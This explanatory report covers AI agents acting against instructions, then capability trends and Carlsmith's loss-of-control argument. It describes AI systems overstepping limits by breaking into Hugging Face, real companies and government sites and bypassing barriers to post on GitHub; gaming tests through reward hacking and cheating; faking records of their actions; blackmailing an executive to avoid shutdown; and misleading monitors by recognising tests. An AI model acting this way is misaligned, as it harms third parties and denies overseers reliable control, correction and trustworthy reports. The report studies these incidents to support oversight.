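Defenders against biological weapons have another advantage because attackers need physical supplies. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious ones, though in 2025 most countries left such checks voluntary. AI can weaken these checks as well as strengthen them. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found that screening software missed some harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. They worked with the software's makers on an update that caught most, but not all, of these proteins.

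If prevention fails, a biological attack is much harder to defend against than a cyberattack. A software company can sometimes release a fix within days, but Britain approved the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine almost 11 months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast for a vaccine.

Many people worry about biological weapons despite the weaker evidence because these weapons could kill so many people. Suppose 1,000 people tried to start an epidemic, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one would succeed is about 10%. If AI raised each person's chance to 1 in 2,000, the overall chance would rise to about 39%. These numbers are invented, and 1,000 may be far too many, since most terrorists choose simpler weapons. But in this example nearly every attempt still fails, so a trial with 153 participants would be very unlikely to detect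 the change.

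## AI agents that act against their instructions

In the attacks described so far, a person told the AI system to attack someone. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers without being told to. They were trying to get a good score on a test, and nothing suggests that they had a grudge or a plan of their own. The way developers train agents helps explain why they broke in to get that score.

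### How training rewards the wrong thing

Agents learn much of their skill through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grading program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reward hacking arises because this adjustment depends only on the score, so if bad work scores well, the model learns to produce it instead of the good work developers want.

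Suppose developers want a program that recognises leap years. The grader tests each program on 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024, and the model can see that list. An honest attempt treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. It scores 3 out of 4, missing 1900 because most century years are exceptions. A cheating attempt answers "yes" for 2000 and 2024 and "no" for every other year, and scores 4 out of 4. Over the years 2001 to 2100, the honest program would make one mistake and the cheating program would make 23, but the grader checks only the four listed years, so training favours the cheating program.

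Developers can hide the list or test more years, and they fix most of the reward hacks they find. But some remain, especially when tasks are complicated. OpenAI gives a real example in its technical report on the July attack. Its researchers asked an agent to recreate software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI adds that it is hard to draw a line between reward hacks and the clever shortcuts people often want an agent to find.

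Impossible tasks are particularly harmful in training. Honest work on them always fails, so only cheating can earn a reward.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could attack software: GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, and a research model it never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it intended each agent to work alone without internet access. The instructions told each agent to exploit one particular flaw and said the agent would fail if it used another method.

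Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since 198 have never been solved by any model. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to fool the scoring program. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. On 11 July, hundreds of agents began targeting Hugging Face, apparently to find clues about the scoring, and about 700 eventually joined the attack.

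According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained internal passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also took some private data and used accounts or software belonging to customers of two other companies. ITPro reports that Hugging Face warned the breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials. OpenAI says its own customers' data were not affected. The breach harmed Hugging Face and people who had trusted it with private data, although the agents were looking for clues about a test, not for anything to sell.

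OpenAI's staff missed several chances to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about earlier ExploitGym agents, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence linking its own agents to it until 20 July.

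SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its methods were not, and that the main lessons are old ones about isolating risky software and protecting passwords. This is sound advice for defenders, but poor security explains why the agents could reach Hugging Face, not why they attacked it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. Even so, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack gathered pace quickly joined in.

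The investigation had limits. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they had only six days on its premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. They could not read all the material, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The number of agents and the damage to Hugging Face are better established than the agents' reasons.

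OpenAI withdrew ExploitGym and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the research model. It also began adding more layers of isolation to its research systems and monitoring agents' written reasoning more closely. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents attacked out-of-bounds systems less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the software and standing instructions that the company uses in its products. If that result holds, customers face much less risk from this behaviour than the July attack might suggest. But these safeguards do little to protect people from models that a company tests without them.

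### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, and the company later found a fourth. In each test, Claude had to find a secret on a fictional company's computer. The prompt said Claude had no internet access, but a setup error had left a connection open.

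| Model | What it did | What happened when there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took passwords and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data | It recognised the company as real but continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and entered a security company's database | It kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
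| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | It stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into systems belonging to third parties | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they found was part of the exercise. It has since changed its mind. In a later assessment, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the earlier context were much more likely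 to recognise that the system was real.

Anthropic concluded that the models had shown "biased reasoning", by interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and "recklessness" in pursuing the task. The most reassuring result in the table, the internal research model's decision to stop, may have been luck, because the model continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns.

These break-ins were rare. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into a real system. It missed the fourth incident, but a later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as severe. Their rarity is less reassuring, however, because some went undetected for months. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest of the first three incidents went undetected for roughly three months. The fourth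 happened in January and came to light only in August.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its cyber tests and added a program that blocks an agent's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asked outside testers to check that every task is solvable and to state limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that an agent may find to be false, such as "You do not have internet access".

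### OpenAI's autumn pause

On 20 September, another OpenAI model gained access to the internet, this time during training rather than in a hacking test. The agent was doing a search task and should have had only a stored copy of the web, but it reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case, its argument that the work was safe, had assumed this could not happen.

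OpenAI stopped that training run, then widened the pause to cover training, evaluation and most tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing its defences further. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was OpenAI's second halt in three months, and that the company expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

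There is no report that anyone was harmed on 20 September. OpenAI had also been reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents searched US government websites and went beyond their instructions. Condon said agents found access keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. In another case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The research group Transluce said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

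In a post on models that work for long periods, OpenAI describes one that improved a method for training small language models. Its user had told it to post the results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. But the project's instructions said to submit results on the public site GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a way past the barriers and submitted them there. Earlier models had given up. No one was harmed, but the example shows how greater persistence can turn conflicting instructions into a security breach.

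### Cheating in tests and in groups

The incidents show that some agents break rules, but not how common this is. The AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, without prompting any model to cheat. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. All five models it tested cheated at least sometimes. When testers asked about it afterwards, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

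Cheating may also become more common as training goes on. OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the July attack and found that cheating had increased during them. Most of it consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a project's saved history.

Such findings depend on someone noticing the cheating. The institute used an AI monitor to read the transcripts and treats its results as lower bounds. In its own review of agent tests, NIST, the American standards agency, had people confirm each successful cheat it reported, but it warns that its software may have missed others. Even if an agent cheated in only 1% of runs, a business that gave it 10,000 similar tasks could expect about 100 cases. The rate in ordinary work may also differ from the rate in tests, because test tasks are not a random sample of what people ask agents to do.

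Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. In July, agents used their message board to share ways of making the records of their actions show things they had not done. About 7% of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined later used these methods, though only in small and obvious trials. Some agents looked for others that had little working budget left and pressed them to run the experiments that could make them fail their own tasks.

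Wijk and colleagues consider it possible that the agents took requests from other agents to be instructions. This innocent explanation is less convincing because the agents realised that the attack was out of scope. The group also achieved things that the investigators think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a long time. Testing agents one at a time could therefore underestimate how far they will go in a group.

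### Staged misbehaviour and its critics

Before 2026, the best-known evidence of misbehaviour came from invented scenarios. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model handling email for a fictional company read messages revealing that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and models from other companies often did the same.

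Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had completely avoided blackmail in this test. This is real progress, though the scenario is now so famous that models may recognise it. Good behaviour in this test also does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, since Claude Opus 4.7, one of these newer models, attacked a real company.

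*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), the most thorough criticism of such experiments, comes from researchers at the AI Security Institute itself. It compares research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers were excited by striking anecdotes. For example, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan, which might have been an invented name for the swan or just two separate signs. Later analysis of another chimpanzee, Nim, found that he was often copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues think that scheming research has similar faults, and they want it to be more rigorous, not to stop. The 2026 incidents are stronger evidence against some of their objections than others.

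Critics say the scenarios are contrived. In the blackmail scenario, the model was given a threat, a secret and few other options. Nobody designed the Hugging Face attack to provoke bad behaviour, and its victims were real, so it is no longer plausible that agents break rules only in scenarios designed to make them. But the conditions of that attack were also unusual, because OpenAI had told its agents to hack something, reduced their safeguards and given many of them impossible tasks. The search task of 20 September and the Slack post are closer to ordinary work, but they are single cases and therefore weak evidence of how common the problem is.

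The behaviour could also be role-play. A language model has learned from many stories in which a threatened machine turns on people, and it may be continuing such a story. The incidents show that the behaviour would still be harmful. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, but its malicious software ran on 15 real systems. The incidents do not rule out role-play, and stories about machines banding together are as familiar as stories about blackmail. The cause matters for prevention, because a model that misjudges what is real may need different training from one that disregards the harm.

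The incidents are even weaker evidence against the complaint that researchers read human motives into text. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board, but this doesn't prove that it was excited, just as Washoe's signs didn't prove that she had invented a word. An agent can also sacrifice its own score for the group without feeling loyalty. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it thinks the habit carried over to unofficial channels. Words such as "recklessness" are useful shorthand, but the evidence for them is what the agents did. Anthropic found no sign in its own incidents that Claude had goals beyond the assigned task.

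Finally, Summerfield and colleagues complain that many studies lack control conditions, comparisons that show what the model would have done under different circumstances. An incident has no control condition, so its cause can't be established from the incident alone. Experiments since then have begun to include such comparisons. When Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 incident, for example, it changed the evidence given to the model and kept the rest of the situation the same.

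Anthropic also tested whether reward hacking in training leads to worse behaviour later. It trained a model on 80 real training tasks that were open to cheating, then compared it with the same model before that training. In simulations, the retrained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The original model did not misbehave to the same degree in the hacking simulations. This is fairly strong evidence that rewarding cheating can cause broader misconduct, but it comes from one model in simulated settings and does not prove that flawed training tasks caused the summer's incidents.

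### Models that recognise tests

Safety tests are meant to predict how a model will behave in real use, which is difficult if the model can distinguish a test from real use. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in 7% of runs where it stated that it was being tested. The comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that recognising a test can make a model look safer than it is.

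Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous, because the model may do things in an apparent game that it would not do to real people. When Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is unsure how far the result applies to the real world. Ignoring the 30% would still be a mistake, because Mythos 5 had also said that the real internet was simulated.

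Suppose a model recognises 80 out of 100 test runs as tests. If it misbehaves in none of those and in five of the other 20, its overall rate of misbehaviour is 5%, but its rate in the runs it believes are real is 25%. Suppose a second model also recognises 80 runs as tests, but treats them as a game and misbehaves in 40 of them, and in only one of the other 20. Its overall rate is 41%, but its rate in the runs it believes are real is 5%. The second model has the worse test result but would be safer in real use. A tester who sees only the overall rate cannot tell which case applies.

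Testers could leave out the runs that a model identifies as tests, but the translations of Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity showed that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. Researchers can also try to suppress this recognition. In 2025, Anthropic weakened the internal activity associated with it in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Such interventions may also disturb other parts of the model's behaviour, so the higher rate may differ from the rate outside tests.

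METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. According to a summary by Pulse Augur, one of METR's main concerns was that the model might recognize when it is being tested, which could weaken the evidence that it is aligned.

A monitor that reads everything a model writes can still be misled. When Anthropic ran one of its new monitors on the records of the summer's incidents, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Another Anthropic monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. Developers can stop an agent from attacking a real system without first establishing whether the agent believes the system is real. That question is harder to avoid when they want to predict how a new model will behave where nobody is monitoring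 it.

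## What trends in AI capability can and cannot show

Arguments about future AI systems usually rest on a trend in present ones. They have four steps:

1. Researchers measure what AI systems released at different dates can do.
2. They fit a curve to the results, which gives a rate of improvement.
3. They assume that the rate will hold until some future date.
4. They conclude that a system with the score predicted for that date could do something important in the world, such as replace a team of engineers.

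Anyone with the data can check the measurements and the fitted curve, but the assumption about the future rate of progress and the conclusion about the world are projections, however good the data are.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, the research group whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, publishes the best-known trend of this kind. It rates models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

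Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software. One takes a person three seconds and asks which of four files is a certain type of program. Another takes about an hour and involves writing a program to convert data from one format to another. One of the longer ones takes eight hours and involves making a tool for testing financial trades run much faster. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the typical time of those who succeeded became the task's length. AI agents then attempted the same tasks, and the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

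chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a new, harder set of tasks. They estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

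A 27-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by how long it takes people. It is often misread as the time a model can work on its own, but a model usually finishes a task much faster than a person would. A model also can't reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A long task is more like repairing a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new fault.

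### Extending the line by a year

The third step of the argument is simple arithmetic:

horizon after m months = 27 hours × 2^(m ÷ doubling time in months)

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | about 270 hours (seven working weeks) | about 2,700 hours (16 working months) |
| 7 months | about 90 hours (two working weeks) | about 290 hours (seven working weeks) |

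The projected horizon is three times as long at the faster rate as at the slower one after one year, and nine times as long after two. Kwa and colleagues calculated in 2025 that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from a horizon of 27 hours, models would reach one month by about September 2027 at the faster rate and June 2028 at the older, slower rate, both earlier than the 2025 forecast.

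Nobody knows which rate will hold, and people have guessed wrong in both directions. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably compelling arguments that models might reach eight-hour time horizons by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached two hours and 17 minutes. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. The slowdown may still come in 2027, but METR's November estimate shows no sign of it.

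### What the number leaves out

The tasks are mostly in software, and AI is much worse at some other kinds of work. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It warned that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

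Judgement is harder to test and seems to lag behind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks as well.

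A success rate of 50% is too low for most employers. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons were about five times shorter at 80% success than at 50%, which would reduce a 27-hour horizon to roughly five hours. METR does not have enough tasks to measure the horizon at 99%. The 50% figure is also an average across tasks. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again would help only with that last group.

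The human times come from people who are new to the project. In a METR test on a few repairs to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If the same ratio applied to a 27-hour task, a maintainer might finish it in 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

Long tasks are also expensive to time, because it means paying skilled people to spend days on each one. METR added more long tasks to its set in January 2026, but it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that were at least eight hours long and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). By May, models had become so capable that METR called any measurement above 16 hours on that set unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from newer tasks, so it and the 50-minute figure from March 2025 are results from different tests.

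These problems affect the horizon more than the doubling time. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would be too, but the number of months between doublings would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time by no more than 10%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but this possible bias has not been tested.

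A doubling of AI's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, whereas tasks longer than that become steadily harder. Models' time horizons could therefore grow from two to 30 minutes with little real improvement. This does not explain the recent speed-up, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

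### Tests and real research work

The fourth step, from test results to the real world, is the weakest. OpenAI published unusually direct evidence on it in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). When staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

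These figures suggest that the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own research is around two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Much of the gap may exist because OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to researchers who know the work, and METR's to newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long in METR's own comparison. Real tasks are also less tidy than test tasks, and some may be impossible.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated time horizons from models' benchmark scores and compared them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam argues that this gap discredits the forecasts, and that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts predict.

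The growth rate matters more than the size of the gap. If real work stays behind tests by a constant factor of ten, it lags by only 3.3 doublings, or one year at the faster rate and just under two at the slower one. If real work improves more slowly than test scores, the gap will keep widening and the extrapolation will become less useful. Less than a year of data from one company can't show which is happening, partly because staff may give agents harder tasks as they come to trust them.

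### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Growing AI capability can also change the trend itself. If AI systems help build their successors, progress may speed up, and those successors may then help even more.

METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees, reviewed internal data and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. Their main evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, on which progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1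 to 2.9. When they included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

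The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to argue that the pace of AI progress has stayed the same apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still reach that conclusion.

If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To reach four units while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these are equally important, the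 pace of discovery rises with the square root of the labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, but raises this to about ten because the easiest improvements get used up.

Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity gain of about twelve times, close to Cotra's estimate. However, people are poor judges of their own productivity, and programmers in published studies gained far less. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

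Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. Yet The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains in an interview published on 29 November. AI could be contributing a lot to progress without making it faster if improvements are also becoming harder to find. The October report deserves more weight than the interview because it includes measurements.

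Even a real acceleration in AI progress would not necessarily cause further acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. More capable models provide more research labour, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Anthropic's doubled pace suggests that a shortage of computing power has not stopped progress from speeding up yet. It could still do so later, when labour is plentiful and progress depends on how quickly ideas can be tested.

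### Forecasts of superhuman AI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became well known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research. In August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum page, called GPT-5's results strong evidence against the scenario. Its chart showed AI completing four-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2025, and GPT-5 had managed 25-minute tasks at that success rate.

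In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using METR's report, that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. They now all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

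Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when the automated researcher will arrive, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between methods is weaker support than it seems, because most of them extend recent trends at Anthropic and several depend on METR's estimate. If that estimate is too high, many of the forecasts will be wrong. The group was also surprised by the pace of progress, which counts against its methods, although progress was faster than it expected, not slower.

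The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a November debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. The gap between 2027 and 2040 overstates the disagreement because the dates refer to different events. An AI system could replace AI researchers years before machines can do every job, including physical ones. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The two sides' estimates of that chance differ by a factor of roughly two or three, and neither side considers it remote.

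Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether success at checkable tasks will carry over to work that needs judgement, and whether computing power will limit what automated researchers can achieve. Evidence on both should arrive soon. Erdil's view would gain support if performance on real research tasks keeps falling further behind test scores through 2027, while the shorter forecasts would gain support if OpenAI's 46% rises to 90% and researchers start giving agents month-long projects.

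### The evidence dilemma

Governments may have to act before anyone knows who is right, a problem the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evidence dilemma". If they wait for proof of a danger, they may act too late to prevent it, but if they act early, they may adopt measures that are useless or harmful.

Delay matters more when AI capabilities grow quickly. Suppose a law takes effect two years after legislators draft it. If horizons double every seven months, the best models' horizons will be about 11 times as long by then. If they double every 3.6 months, they will be about 100 times as long.

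Covid-19 is an example of a trend that continued while a government waited. Infections in Britain were doubling every few days in March 2020, and the country locked down on 23 March. The official inquiry later cited modelling which suggested that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, most of which were still only a projection in early March.

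Forecasts of overpopulation show the opposite danger. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Population growth slowed and harvests improved, so famine on that scale did not happen. But fear of overpopulation had already contributed to terrible policies, including the sterilisation of millions of people in India in the mid-1970s, many of them under pressure.

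A trend can also break while a related one continues. The clock speed of computer processors rose for decades and then stalled in the mid-2000s, because faster chips produced too much heat, but manufacturers kept fitting more transistors onto each chip. Someone who had extrapolated clock speed would have been wrong about future clock speeds but right that computers would become far more powerful. Time horizons could mislead too, since models might keep improving on METR's tasks without becoming much more useful, or stall on them while improving at something else.

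A trend is easier to extrapolate when we know what drives it. Epidemiologists understood how Covid spread, so they had good reason to expect infections to keep doubling until people changed their behaviour. Nobody has a comparable theory of how computing power and research effort increase the length of tasks AI can complete. The AI trend therefore deserves less confidence than the Covid one, but it could speed up as well as slow down.

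Governments and companies can reduce the dilemma by deciding in advance which measurement will trigger which action. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, which applies whether the company observes the doubling or only expects it. Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold based on its expectations. Such a rule depends on the quality of the measurement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. METR could make that judgement because Anthropic gave it private data that legislators and the public have not seen.

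## The argument that people could lose control of advanced AI

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it could still shut them down. The most serious argument about AI risk is that people may one day build systems they can't shut down. Nobody has seen that happen, so this is a projection, but incidents and tests support some steps of the argument.

### Carlsmith's six premises

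In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises and assigned a probability to each. Carlsmith is a philosopher who at the time worked for Open Philanthropy, the donor now called Coefficient Giving. His argument concerns what he calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems, which have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They also model the world well enough to work out what they would gain from having power over people.

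| By 2070 | Carlsmith's 2021 estimate | Running product | Support in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | Capability measured for several of the parts |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Companies already sell AI agents |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Behaviour observed in weaker systems, otherwise projection |
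| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Behaviour observed on a tiny scale, otherwise projection |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Projection |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | A value judgement |

Each estimate after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true, so Carlsmith multiplies them:

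0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the total to more than 10%. In November 2025 he left Open Philanthropy to help shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models. His *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* puts the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and says that no one, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

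Progress in AI capability mainly affects the first two premises. If both were certain, Carlsmith's other four probabilities would put the risk at 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 9.9%, nearly double his original estimate. Anyone who puts the risk much above 10% must therefore be more pessimistic than he was in 2021 about safety or about people's ability to respond.

### What the multiplication can hide

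Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, but people find it hard to estimate each one as if the earlier premises had come true. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of two steps in an argument independently has a 90% chance of happening if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that both happen is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1², or 41%. Someone who overlooked the connection and multiplied 50% by 50% would get 25%.

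The result can also depend on how many premises an author divides the argument into. Someone who never gives a premise more than a 90% probability can't get more than 59% from five premises, or 35% from ten. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* makes this complaint about a sceptical blogger who split the argument into five stages, and notes that Yudkowsky named the error the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith checked for it by rewriting his argument with three premises. He got about 5% again, though by then he knew what answer to expect.

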